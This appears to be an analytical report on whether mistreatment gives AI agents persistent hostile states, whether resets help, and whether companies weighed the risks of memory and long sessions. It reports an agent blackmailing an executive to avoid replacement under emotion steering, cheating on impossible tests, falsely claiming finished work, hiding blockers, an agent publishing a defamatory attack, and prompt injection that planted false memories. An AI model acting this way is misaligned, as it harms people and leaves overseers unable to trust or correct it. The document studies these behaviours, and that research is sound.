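1. Mistreatment can put a model into a hostile state.
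2. That state persists in the conversation history, in summaries or in memory.
3. Persistence makes harmful action more likely.
4. A reset removes the state.

A hostile state here means a disposition to oppose or harm someone, which makes a model more likely than usual to threaten, deceive or sabotage. The definition covers only behaviour, so it leaves open whether the model feels anything. It excludes justified opposition, such as refusing to help with fraud.

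The value of resets depends heavily on the second premise. Suppose a hostile state survives from one session to the next with probability *q*. It then affects 1/(1 − *q*) sessions on average, including the one in which it arose. That is ten sessions if *q* is 0.9 and two if *q* is 0.5. A reset after every session lowers both figures to one, but no further, because it comes too late for the session in which the mistreatment happened.

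### Rejected work and rude managers

To find out whether bad working conditions change what agents express, Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four. Its job was to summarise a technical document according to strict criteria. The researchers varied four conditions:

| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | The manager accepts it quickly with clear feedback, or rejects adequate work for five or six rounds without explanation |
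| Pay | Equal, unequal by performance, unequal by coin flip, or higher for a system run by a human |
| Manager | Respectful, or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | No stated consequences, or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

These make 32 combinations. The researchers ran 3,680 sessions, an average of 115 per combination, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They then had the agents rate political statements from 1 to 7.

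After repeated rejection, the models expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system. The shift was 2% to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. For Sonnet 4.5 it was 0.6 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium to large effect. A shift can be small on the scale but large in standard deviations if a model's answers barely vary between sessions. Sonnet 4.5 also became more favourable to unions and redistribution, but the other two models did not.

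The manager's tone and the pay made no big difference. This counts against the first premise, because rudeness and unfair pay are closer to what people usually mean by mistreatment than extra rounds of editing are. The agents whose work was rejected also had longer sessions than the others. An experiment in which the manager accepts the work in each of six rounds would show whether the rejection or the session length caused the shift.

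A sceptical opinion about society is also very different from a disposition to harm anyone. The experiment did not measure slacking, although Fortune (2026) introduced the study by asking whether AI might be a slacker, even a Marxist. The researchers plan to test later whether such agents shirk or sabotage their tasks. They also saw clear signs in some of the agents' writing that the models recognised they were in a study, which makes it harder to apply the results to ordinary work.

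### How a state could outlast a session

In a follow-up with 320 sessions, Hall and colleagues asked agents to write a short note for a future instance working in a different setting. The notes rarely mentioned politics but nearly always described the working conditions. New agents read the notes and then did the pleasant version of the job. On average, the attitudes expressed by agents who read notes from rejected workers shifted in the same direction as those workers' had.

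The researchers call this follow-up preliminary. They also invited reflection by asking the agent for the most important things it had "noticed, learned, or realized". A file limited to practical tips might carry less of the attitude. The notes could also be mild. In one, Gemini 3 Pro urged its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice", but also to "simply execute the task as given".

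Besides the text of its notes and histories, a model might carry something like a mood in its internal activity, which nobody could see by reading the conversation. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for one in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". They then averaged the model's activations over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them an emotion vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to that emotion, much as the assistant axis corresponds to the model's normal character.

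These vectors were mostly local, tracking whichever emotion was relevant to the passage the model was reading or writing. In one programming task, the "desperate" vector grew more active as successive attempts failed and less active once a solution passed the tests. The researchers found no evidence of an emotional state held in persistent activity. The model can still take account of an earlier emotion, because attention lets it draw on the passages where that emotion was active.

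For the second premise, this means that any accumulated hostility is carried in the text. The KV cache is computed from that text, so it holds no separate mood. The influence of hostile text can fade even while the text remains. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the assistant axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, and one of their models returned to normal after several practical questions.

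Memory could make a grievance last longer than a full transcript would. In the tests by Bensal and colleagues, short notes often kept a user's mistaken belief but left out the assistant's correction. A note might similarly keep a complaint but leave out the apology that followed, although those tests concerned beliefs and moral questions, not grievances.

### From internal state to harmful action

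The same emotion vectors provide the strongest evidence that a model's internal state affects its conduct. Sofroniew and colleagues placed the model in a fictional company as an email agent called Alex. The agent finds out from the company's emails that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers then strengthened or weakened individual vectors while the model worked, by an amount equal to 5% of the typical size of its activations:

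| Change to the model's activations | Runs in which it blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |

Anger had a less regular effect. Blackmail peaked at a low dose and then declined, because at a high dose the agent revealed the affair to the whole company, which was still harmful but gave up its leverage. Weakening "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model's reasoning showed fewer moral reservations. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail.

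The evidence that desperation leads to harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that hostility, in the everyday sense, does. Desperation also increased cheating on programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of runs with "desperate" strongly suppressed and about 70% with it strongly increased. In an example with moderately increased desperation, the model's written reasoning stayed composed while it cheated, so someone who checks an agent's messages for angry language could miss the cheating.

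Anger inside the model is not a reliable warning sign either. The "angry" vector was active while Claude reasoned about a request to get more gambling revenue out of young, low-income players, a request Claude then refused. A safeguard that suppressed every sign of anger might interfere with such refusals.

The blackmail experiment provides limited evidence about resets for two reasons. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognised such tests too readily to blackmail anyone. They also changed the activations directly instead of letting a long history build up. In a separate comparison, they ran six versions of the scenario 50 times each without changing the activations, and versions that activated "desperate" more strongly tended to produce more blackmail. So text alone can affect how often the model blackmails, but the experiment doesn't show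 that mistreatment spread over many sessions adds up to the same effect.

Repeated failure plausibly links the two studies, since both used Sonnet 4.5. An agent whose manager rejects its work six times without explanation is in much the same position as one that keeps failing an impossible test. But Hall and colleagues didn't measure activations, and Sofroniew and colleagues didn't ask about politics.

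### An agent's attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, free charting software with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent had proposed a change to make the code slightly faster, in response to a task labeled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh had rejected the proposal because the project requires that a human understand any new code.

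The agent then published an attack on Shambaugh, which he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. It had searched his past work and looked for personal information about him, and it accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". Some of the details were false.

Records from the code-sharing site GitHub show the agent working at regular intervals for 59 hours, and it published the post eight hours in, according to Shambaugh's *Forensics and More Fallout* (2026). In mid-February, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh's *The Operator Came Forward* (2026) gives a 75% probability that the agent acted without direction,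 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human wrote the post while pretending to be an AI.

These odds are one person's judgement, and the only activity logs he had were from GitHub. 404 Media warns that people are overhyping such agents and that humans posing as AI were very active on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Even if the agent acted alone, the case doesn't fit the first premise well. Shambaugh turned down one proposal under an existing policy, which isn't mistreatment. A more likely cause is SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. This agent's version described the agent as "a scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down".

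The file is better evidence for the second premise. It contained the line "These files _are_ your memory", along with a note that each session starts fresh and an invitation to keep updating the files. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" was added. The agent may have written the line itself, perhaps after spending time on Moltbook, in which case a combative disposition had built up over several sessions. The operator also switched between models from different companies, so the agent's files could have carried that disposition through the whole project, but no single model could have.

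Events contradicted the third premise. The agent published an apology within the same 59 hours, and Shambaugh saw no further attacks from it, although it went on submitting code to other projects. Its disposition may have stayed the same, but it did not retaliate more as its history accumulated.

### What a reset would remove

A full reset should remove a hostile state that exists only in a conversation, because the model's weights haven't changed and its emotion vectors depend on the text. Finding every copy of that text is difficult. Clearing MJ Rathbun's session before it contacted matplotlib would have left "Don't stand down" in its personality file. Restoring OpenClaw's standard file would have removed the line, but the standard file contains an instruction for the agent to modify it, so the process could have started again.

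Published text is even harder to clear. The agent wrote a second post about the dispute and listed "Fight back" as one of the lessons. A later session could find the post on the web, much as Bing's search results brought back its old conversations.

A reset also leaves the cause in place. If six unexplained rejections shift an agent's attitudes, an agent that is reset every morning and given the same job will shift again each day. The operator would do better to have the manager explain what is wrong with the work, which would probably improve the summaries too.

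Checking an agent's notes is a narrower alternative to deleting everything. Hall and colleagues point out that operators are unlikely to read these files closely, since agents write them for other agents. They also warn that heavy filtering could remove the practical knowledge that makes the notes useful. For a small file like SOUL.md, reading each change before it takes effect seems feasible, and would have shown the operator the line "Don't stand down".

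### Hostile text as role-play

A sceptic can accept all this evidence and still deny that any model has held a grudge. In human writing, overworked employees complain and rejected contributors accuse maintainers of gatekeeping, so a model given the start of such a story may just be continuing it. Hall and colleagues largely agree. They describe their agents as adopting the persona of someone who does grinding work, and they do not claim that the models are conscious.

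This explains where the hostility comes from, but the hostility can still do harm. Shambaugh compares the agent to a burglar. It doesn't matter to the homeowner whether the burglar is a career criminal or is just trying out the lifestyle. Sofroniew and colleagues give a more technical reason. A model does its work by playing the assistant character, so whatever shapes the character also shapes the work. Their blackmail results show this directly.

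Role-play does change when we should expect hostility to appear, though. A person with a grudge may hide it and wait for an opportunity, whereas a model that continues a pattern should become hostile mainly when the text suggests it. The survey, the request for opinion pieces, and a personality file that told an agent to push back all suggested hostility in this way. An agent that enters invoices all day gets few such prompts, so a bitter note in its memory might have little effect. A change of subject or a clear explanation might then work as well as a reset, without the user losing anything.

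Current evidence favours this account over a lasting grudge, because the emotion vectors were local and the matplotlib agent soon apologised. The evidence can't rule out something more persistent in agents that rewrite their own instructions for months.

### What else a reset erases

A reset deletes the useful guidance in an agent's history along with any grievances. After the attack on Shambaugh, the operator told the agent to "act more professional". The agent later commented that it had also been told not to waste tokens arguing with maintainers. If that guidance existed only in the agent's history, a reset would have deleted it along with the dispute, and the agent might have repeated the mistake in its next session.

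A long, friendly history may also make cooperation easier, for instance because it contains the user's explanations of past decisions. But when Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the "loving" vector, the model encouraged a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters. By default, it had politely disagreed. Some of what feels like a good relationship may therefore be sycophancy, in which case a reset would benefit the user.

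Deletion can also destroy evidence. Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent for the history of its personality file, because that could have shown whether a person or the agent had written the combative lines. He later asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. Investigators also can't study a user's mistreatment of an assistant after the company has erased the conversation.

A company can answer this objection by clearing the model's context but storing a copy of the records for investigators, without ever giving the model that copy. It would have to limit access and storage time, since the copy would also contain the user's private messages.

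### If models have interests

The welfare objection is harder to answer. *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (Long, Sebo and Sims, 2025) considers what common safety measures would mean if AI systems could be harmed. Some of these measures would raise serious questions about constraint, deception, surveillance, alteration and death if applied to humans or animals. The paper concludes that the tension between safety and welfare is moderately strong. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, calls identifying this tension the field's sharpest conceptual contribution.

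Long, Sebo and Sims include periodic resets among these measures. They cite *Deployment corrections* by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), a framework for dealing with dangers that emerge after a model's release. A human comparison shows the problem with resets. If an employer abused a worker and then erased her memory so that she wouldn't retaliate, the erasure would make the abuse worse.

Whether the comparison holds depends on what, if anything, has the interests:

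- If it is the model's weights, a reset changes nothing, because the weights stay as they were.
- If it is a single session, a reset ends it, but so does every user who closes a chat and never returns.
- If it is a character that continues through memory, a reset takes away its past. This version gives the objection most force, and it became more relevant as companies added memory.

Asking the models doesn't settle the matter. Robert Long, one of the three philosophers, questioned Claude about its situation before a release. He told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that it readily described loneliness between conversations and distress at not carrying memories forward. He takes such reports seriously but also sees reason to doubt them. The loneliness is especially doubtful, since no computation connects one conversation to the next. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 about its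 own retirement, it gave a different answer. It said obsolescence would be unsettling if it had anything like continuous experience, but it saw "no loss of accumulated life experiences or relationships" because it kept no memories between conversations. By that reasoning, an assistant with memory would lose experiences and relationships when it was retired.

A reset could also benefit a model. If a history full of abuse keeps the model in a state that is bad for it, deleting the history ends that state. The welfare case against resets is therefore strongest when the history is rich and mostly good, which is also when the safety case for resets is weakest. For a short session of mostly insults, welfare and safety may well both favor a reset.

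*Understand, align, cooperate* makes this point more broadly, arguing that many of the best measures protect both people and AI systems, though it accepts that there are real tensions. Preventing mistreatment is the obvious candidate, and it doesn't require deleting anything. It removes the cause of the hostility if the first premise is true, and it spares models harm if they have interests.

### Claude's ability to end a conversation

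In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer applications. It did this mainly to explore AI welfare, though it said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. In tests before its release, Opus 4 had shown what Anthropic called a pattern of apparent distress with users who sought harmful content, and it tended to end such conversations when it could.

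Claude may use the ability only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect an abusive user have failed, or when the user asks it to end the chat. It differs from a session cap in almost every respect:

| | Session cap, as in Bing Chat | Claude's ability to end a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A fixed number of turns | Persistent abuse, or the user's request |
| Who it affects | Everyone who reaches the limit | Very few users |
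| What happens to the history | The software clears it | It remains, but the user can't add new messages at the end |
| What the user can do next | Start again from nothing | Start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there |

Ending a conversation stops further abuse in that thread and preserves the record of it, so it avoids two of the objections to resets. It does less about persistence, because the user can go back to an earlier message and try again. Anthropic also announced the feature before Claude had cross-session memory, so the announcement did not settle what later chats may draw from a conversation Claude has ended.

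It also would not have helped in the cases that come closest to a grievance. The manager in Hall and colleagues' experiment gave tedious feedback but was not extremely abusive. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, outside Anthropic's applications, and nobody had abused it before it published its attack.

Anthropic made one exception, directing Claude not to end a conversation when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. A person in a crisis may be abusive and still need the assistant to stay.

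## Whether companies weighed the risks of accumulated state

Anthropic saw signs of apparent distress when it tested a model before release, and it then let Claude end abusive chats. The published record on whether companies weighed the risks of longer sessions, memory and compaction is much less complete.

A company can mention a risk in an announcement without having thought hard about it. Here, a company seriously weighed a risk if it passes four tests:

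1. It named the risk before release.
2. It measured how often the problem occurred, or how bad it was.
3. The result could still have delayed or changed the product.
4. It did delay or change the product.

The fourth test should be applied with some leniency, because a company that measures a risk and finds it small has no reason to change anything. A change without a measurement is weaker evidence that the company weighed the risk, since it may only be reacting to bad publicity.

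The risks also differ. Privacy risks arise when stored information reaches a person or a task it shouldn't. Security risks cover attacks that persist in memory and actions the user did not authorise, including those taken after the assistant loses an instruction. Long contact can harm users' wellbeing by deepening a crisis, a delusion or dependence on the assistant. A fourth risk is hostility from the model.

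The table includes only what companies published about a release, and only where they connected the risk to long sessions, memory or compaction. A dash means they made no such connection.

| Release | Privacy | Security | Users' wellbeing | Model hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer Bing sessions, 2023 | – | – | – | Named, changed |
| ChatGPT's saved memories, 2024 | Named, changed | – | – | – |
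| ChatGPT's memory of all chats, 2025 | Delayed in Europe | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with compaction, 2025 | – | Named, measured, could have changed | – | Related behaviour measured |
| Million-token window at standard price, 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, 2026 | Named, measured, changed | Named, measured, changed | Measured in the underlying model | Related behaviour measured |

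### Longer sessions at Bing

Microsoft identified the problem with long sessions only after testers had started using Bing Chat, so the launch does not show that it weighed the risk beforehand. Its later decision to loosen the session cap is a fairer case, because by then it knew what could happen. When it first raised the cap, it wrote that it was working on the best way to bring back longer chats "responsibly", Windows Central reported.

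Microsoft raised the limit six times in 104 days, and it could have stopped at any step. That satisfies the third test and, if a slow return counts as a change, the fourth. But Microsoft published no measurements of how the chatbot behaved at any of the new lengths. Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft vice president, introduced the last increase with "Good news", according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

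### Memory as a privacy question

In February 2024 OpenAI wrote that memory "brings additional privacy and safety considerations". It named two, bias and the storage of sensitive information such as health details. It did not explain the concern about bias, but an assistant that has stored a user's sex or nationality could, for example, give different career advice because of it.

OpenAI also steered ChatGPT away from saving health details unasked, and let users turn memory off or use temporary chats. It planned to give each GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT that anyone can build) its own memory, so a GPT that recommends novels would not have access to what a user had told ChatGPT about her divorce. OpenAI said that the builders would not see users' memories.

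OpenAI said in the announcement that it was taking steps to "assess and mitigate biases", but it reported no measurements of any kind. It said the small first rollout was meant to learn how useful memory was. The steering also did not always work, as the health details in Dash and colleagues' donated histories show.

OpenAI did not mention security. In May 2024 Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes Embrace The Red, showed that a document or web page could plant a false memory in ChatGPT. OpenAI treated his report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. That September he published a stronger demonstration, in which a planted memory made the ChatGPT app for Mac send the user's later conversations to his server. Without memory, the attack would have ended with the original chat. OpenAI then blocked that method of stealing data.

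When ChatGPT gained access to all past chats in April 2025, OpenAI repeated its instructions for turning memory off but named no new risk. It held the feature back in much of Europe, most likely because of data protection law. Privacy was the only risk of memory over which an outside authority could readily delay a release.

Two weeks after the upgrade, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that it withdrew within days because the model was too sycophantic. In a review on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. According to the review, some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. The decision concerned a model update rather than memory, but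 the review is one of the clearest public accounts of a company receiving a warning in time and giving more weight to favourable test results.

### Compaction as a source of hacking ability

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, discusses compaction mainly as something that makes a model better at hacking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, so the company needed to know how capable the model was at its best. Hacking tasks involve many commands with long outputs, which quickly fill a context window, so OpenAI let the model use up to ten windows per task.

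The longer runs seem to have helped. OpenAI's cyber range is a set of simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. OpenAI compared four models and reported results for all of them on four scenarios. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four scenarios, GPT-5-Codex two, GPT-5.1 one and GPT-5 none. The company's Safety Advisory Group still judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of the threshold for "High" cyber capability.

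Outside testers made less use of compaction:

| Tester | Use of compaction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, a security company | Limited, for lack of time | Solved 26 of 41 hacking challenges, compared with 29 for GPT-5 |
| METR | Had the software, but saw no significant gain over its usual setup | A 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | On, for task types in which at least one run had exceeded 100,000 tokens | Slightly better performance overall, worse in some settings |

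Irregular found the model about as capable as GPT-5 or slightly weaker, while OpenAI found it much stronger. The challenges differed, so compaction may not fully explain the gap. But if outside testers can't use the feature that sets a model apart, they may be testing a weaker system than customers get. The Safety Advisory Group recommended making sure third parties draw out a model's full abilities.

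Apollo tested for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. This is the closest the card comes to discussing model hostility. Apollo found that the model schemed about as much as other recent models, and that the surrounding software did not significantly change how often it deceived. In some tasks, however, the model falsely claimed to have finished work more often than GPT-5 did.

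OpenAI reports no test of whether a user's instruction survives compaction. Its closest test covers destructive actions. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to destroy data when they came across a user's edits partway through a task, so it trained the new model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits and rewarded it for leaving them alone. The model can still read those edits in the files after any number of compactions, but an instruction such as "Delete nothing until I confirm" may exist only in the chat, where compaction could remove it.

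The missing test would have been simple. Shiyang Chen and Wang and colleagues ran their experiments in 2026, too late to warn OpenAI, but it was obvious without a study that a summary can leave things out. OpenAI did limit the damage an agent could do if its summary left something out. By default, Codex ran without network access and could edit files only in its current workspace, and these limits apply regardless of what is in the model's context.

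The Preparedness Framework helps explain the gap. Because of it, OpenAI measured compaction as a source of dangerous capabilities. Losing an instruction doesn't make a model more capable, so it doesn't cross any of the framework's thresholds.

By September 2026 OpenAI was openly describing the problem as one of quality. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, it wrote that each compaction can leave out details, such as why a fix failed, and that previous models sometimes lost track of earlier constraints. Codex now lets Astra keep notes across context windows and search the older windows for requirements missing from the notes. Users had to turn this on at first, but OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks.

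This does address the problem, because the exact words of an instruction stay available. Astra also scored 96.3% on the eight-needle version of the MRCR recall test with contexts of 512,000 to one million tokens, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But a search helps only if the model has reason to suspect that a rule exists.

### The million-token announcement

Anthropic's March 2026 announcement covers price, recall, larger media limits and praise from customers. It does not discuss safety, so it fails all four tests.

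That is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because developers could already use the million-token window in a trial and the announcement mainly changed the price. Anthropic publishes its safety tests in system cards, and the tests for models such as Claude Opus 4.5 include multi-turn conversations.

The change still affected how people worked, because Claude Code now used the full window automatically on several plans, and many sessions could grow five times as long before compaction. This protects instructions from bad summaries but also keeps more old text in the model's context, and Anthropic mentioned only the benefit.

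### Agents that never log off

OpenAI came closest to passing all four tests with dots, which it launched on 29 September 2026. A dot is an always-on agent with its own cloud computer and browser. It handles recurring work and follows up by text message, email and Slack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) examines in an appendix how this persistence affects the model's behaviour.

In one test, a dot completed an initial task, then five or ten related tasks, and then a final one, all in the same environment. What it was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so. OpenAI found moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. It found no severe violations.

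More tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong, which explains part of the rise. Suppose each task carries the same independent risk *p* of a violation, and a sample counts as a violation if any of its tasks has one. Then 1 − (1 − *p*)⁷ = 0.086 gives a risk of about 1.3% per task, and twelve tasks should produce violations in about 14% of samples. The observed figure is higher, which could be chance or could mean that boundaries become harder to keep as the history grows. Results for twelve tasks improved when the model had an explicit budget for reasoning.

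The other tests of persistence went better:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Permissions or scope change in the middle of a task | 45 of 49 passes, including all 17 cases with an explicit change of permission |
| 500 emails arrive in a run, 166 of them attacks | No successful attack in 100 runs |
| An attacker refines one email over many attempts | No success in 2,638 attempts |
| Misleading hints suggest what the agent should do next | No misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks |

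With no successes in 100 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% per run, at the 95% confidence level. The attempts with a refined email provide little evidence about accumulated state, because the agent began each one with no memory of the earlier ones.

OpenAI also gave the model deadlines of up to a simulated year. It tried to get around a warning in 17.2% of runs with a four-minute deadline and 15.0% with a year-long one. This is reassuring about long deadlines, but giving an agent a year-long deadline doesn't give it a year of accumulated history.

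Human testers who tried to trick dots found weaknesses in how the agents asked for confirmation and handled sensitive disclosures. OpenAI tightened its confirmation rules and retested some of the scenarios before launch. For privacy and security, it had therefore identified a risk, measured it and changed the product. OpenAI evidently considered moderate violations tolerable, since it released dots despite the 19.7% figure, which it published.

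OpenAI also used a method that accounts for accumulated state when testing the underlying model. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, kept each preceding conversation unchanged, and had Astra generate the next turn. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 cases, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike most experiments, this one used real conversation histories. OpenAI used them to compare models, but the same data could also show whether misbehaviour becomes more common after long histories.

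OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", in which a model fails to report an obstacle it ran into. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra. If a persistent agent left an obstacle out of its notes, the next session could treat an unfinished step as done. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks decline, so a bad test result can lead OpenAI to change a product.

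### Tests of long conversations about distress

Companies mostly measured effects on users' wellbeing after release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it was still working on better tests for conversations about distress. It updated the model on 3 October with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published later that month, reported that unsatisfactory replies had fallen by 65% to 80%.

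By September 2026 OpenAI was testing models in long conversations before release. The GPT-6 Astra system card covers extended conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, held with simulated users who react to each reply. OpenAI writes that this can reveal problems that emerge only over long exchanges. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on a smaller model from October, includes the same kind of test.

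The score is the share of all replies that comply with OpenAI's policies, so it can be high even if compliance drops late in a conversation. A model that violates the policies in two of a conversation's 40 replies scores 95%, whether those are the first two or the last two. Measuring compliance by turn number would show whether safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer.

Outsiders have begun to run such tests too. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of 77 model variants, with more than 50,000 simulated conversations between models and people in crisis. Newer models responded much better to an obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. The conversations contained over a million messages and averaged about ten turns each, far shorter than the months of contact described in recent lawsuits. OpenAI's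 *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday difficulties as well as emergencies.

### Lawsuits that treat memory as a defect

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They argue that features of ChatGPT's design, including its memory, humanlike manner and readiness to agree, made their son dependent on it.

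The parents also argue that the information ChatGPT had stored should have helped protect their son. According to their complaint, the software had recorded his age and how heavily he relied on it, and OpenAI's moderation system had flagged hundreds of his messages, but OpenAI never ended a conversation. The parents asked the court to order the company to end conversations about self-harm automatically. Anthropic, by contrast, instructed Claude to stay with users at imminent risk.

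Raine died the day after ChatGPT began drawing on all past chats, so the case mainly concerns saved memories and long conversations. In November 2025, OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

Earlier that month, lawyers had filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, four over suicides and three over delusions or other psychological harm. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI had designed persistent memory, among other features, to hold users' attention. When OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint, no court had ruled on whether memory is a design defect.

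Whether companies weighed the risks matters in these cases under California law. Under a 1978 decision, *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a design can be defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the harm, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater. A company with no risk measurements from before release to offer as evidence has to assemble its case afterwards.

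Whether a chatbot counts as a product is less settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, over the death of a 14-year-old. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the question.

### Reminders and time limits

Companies and legislators responded to such cases mostly by limiting how long people talk to assistants. Some measures limit the user's time with the assistant, while others limit the model's accumulated state.

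| Measure | What it does | User's exposure | Model's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's break reminders, August 2025 | Suggest a break during long sessions | Falls if the user agrees | Unchanged |
| ChatGPT's parental controls, September 2025 | Let parents set quiet hours and turn memory off | Falls | Falls if a parent turns memory off |
| New York's law on AI companions, November 2025 | Requires a notice at least every three hours that the companion is not human | May fall | Unchanged |
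| Character.AI's rule for minors, November 2025 | Ends open-ended chat for users under 18, after a transition with a daily limit of two hours | Ends | No new history builds up |
| California's SB 243, January 2026 | Requires a reminder at least every three hours, for users known to be minors, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | May fall | Unchanged |
| China's draft rules on humanlike AI, December 2025 | Would require a pop-up after two hours of continuous use, and an option to delete chat records | May fall | Falls if the user deletes the records |

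A teenager who takes a break after a reminder can come back an hour later and continue the same chat, and the software sends the model everything that was there before. Bing's session cap, by contrast, cleared the history even if the user started again at once.

The thresholds are also much looser. Kevin Roose sent Bing 61 messages in two hours, about one every two minutes. At that pace, a five-turn cap would take effect after ten minutes, and a session would reach 15 questions, the length at which Microsoft saw problems, after half an hour. China's pop-up would appear around turn 60 and California's reminder around turn 90.

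A break can still help. The user may sleep or talk to somebody else. Since a model's drift depends heavily on what the user has just written, a calmer user may get calmer replies even if the conversation history is unchanged.

The American laws treat persistence as part of the danger. SB 243 applies to chatbots that can sustain a relationship over many interactions, and New York's definition of an AI companion refers to keeping information from earlier sessions. Both laws regulate what the company tells the user and how it responds to signs of suicidal thoughts, but they don't limit what the software may remember. As a side effect, a company that wanted to avoid these rules would have a reason to give its chatbot less memory.

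Parental controls are the only correction that directly addresses cross-session memory. They work only if a parent has linked the accounts and chooses to use the setting, and they don't affect what builds up within a single conversation.

### The companies' defence

The best argument that the companies weighed the risks starts with their gradual release of these features. Microsoft raised Bing's limit in small steps, and OpenAI widened access to memory in stages. The rebuilt memory of 2026 went first to paying users in the United States, according to Aesop Academy (2026).

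Microsoft also argued in the product's first week that a company can't improve this kind of assistant "solely in the lab". The argument has some merit, because people use assistants in ways that no tester would think of, and some of the earliest evidence about long sessions came from the public.

However, a small rollout is likely to reveal only common problems. If a feature seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 people has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. A trial with a million people would almost certainly include several. Among a billion users, the same rate would mean 10,000 people seriously harmed. A trial that lasts weeks would also miss harm that takes months to develop. A company can use a staged release to weigh a risk only if someone is looking for that risk.

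Off switches work well against some of the privacy risk, because a person who doesn't want an assistant to remember details about her health can turn memory off. They do less to protect wellbeing, since people who have come to rely on an assistant's memory are among the least likely to turn it off. Users of coding agents usually have no comparable switch for compaction. They can start a new session, but then they also lose the history that compaction would have kept.

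Persistence also has safety benefits, which a company would have delayed by delaying these features. OpenAI's safety summaries carry warning signs from one chat to another, and a longer context window postpones the summarizing that can drop an instruction.

Finally, companies deliberate in private. OpenAI describes its published account of the safeguards for dots as a summary of an internal report that its Safety Advisory Group and leaders used in deciding to launch. It withholds details that could help attackers. That reason is convincing for details about hacking and biological weapons, but much weaker for the share of users' instructions that is kept when a conversation is summarized, since that figure would be very useful to customers and hardly help an attacker.

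### What the documents cannot show

Companies may have run tests without publishing the results. Microsoft had simulated conversations and an automatic scoring system by April 2023 but released no scores. A dash in the table therefore means only that the company published no results, which is weaker evidence that it didn't test than an admission would be.

Companies are silent partly because of how they organise their safety documents. They publish system cards for models, and memory is software around a model. OpenAI introduced memory in 2024 and extended it in 2025 by changing ChatGPT around models it had already released, so no new system card was due. The appendix on dots shows that OpenAI can document a product in the same way.

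Public documents also reveal little about a company's motives or what it would have done with a worse result. If violations had reached 40%, OpenAI might have held dots back, or it might have called that rate tolerable too.

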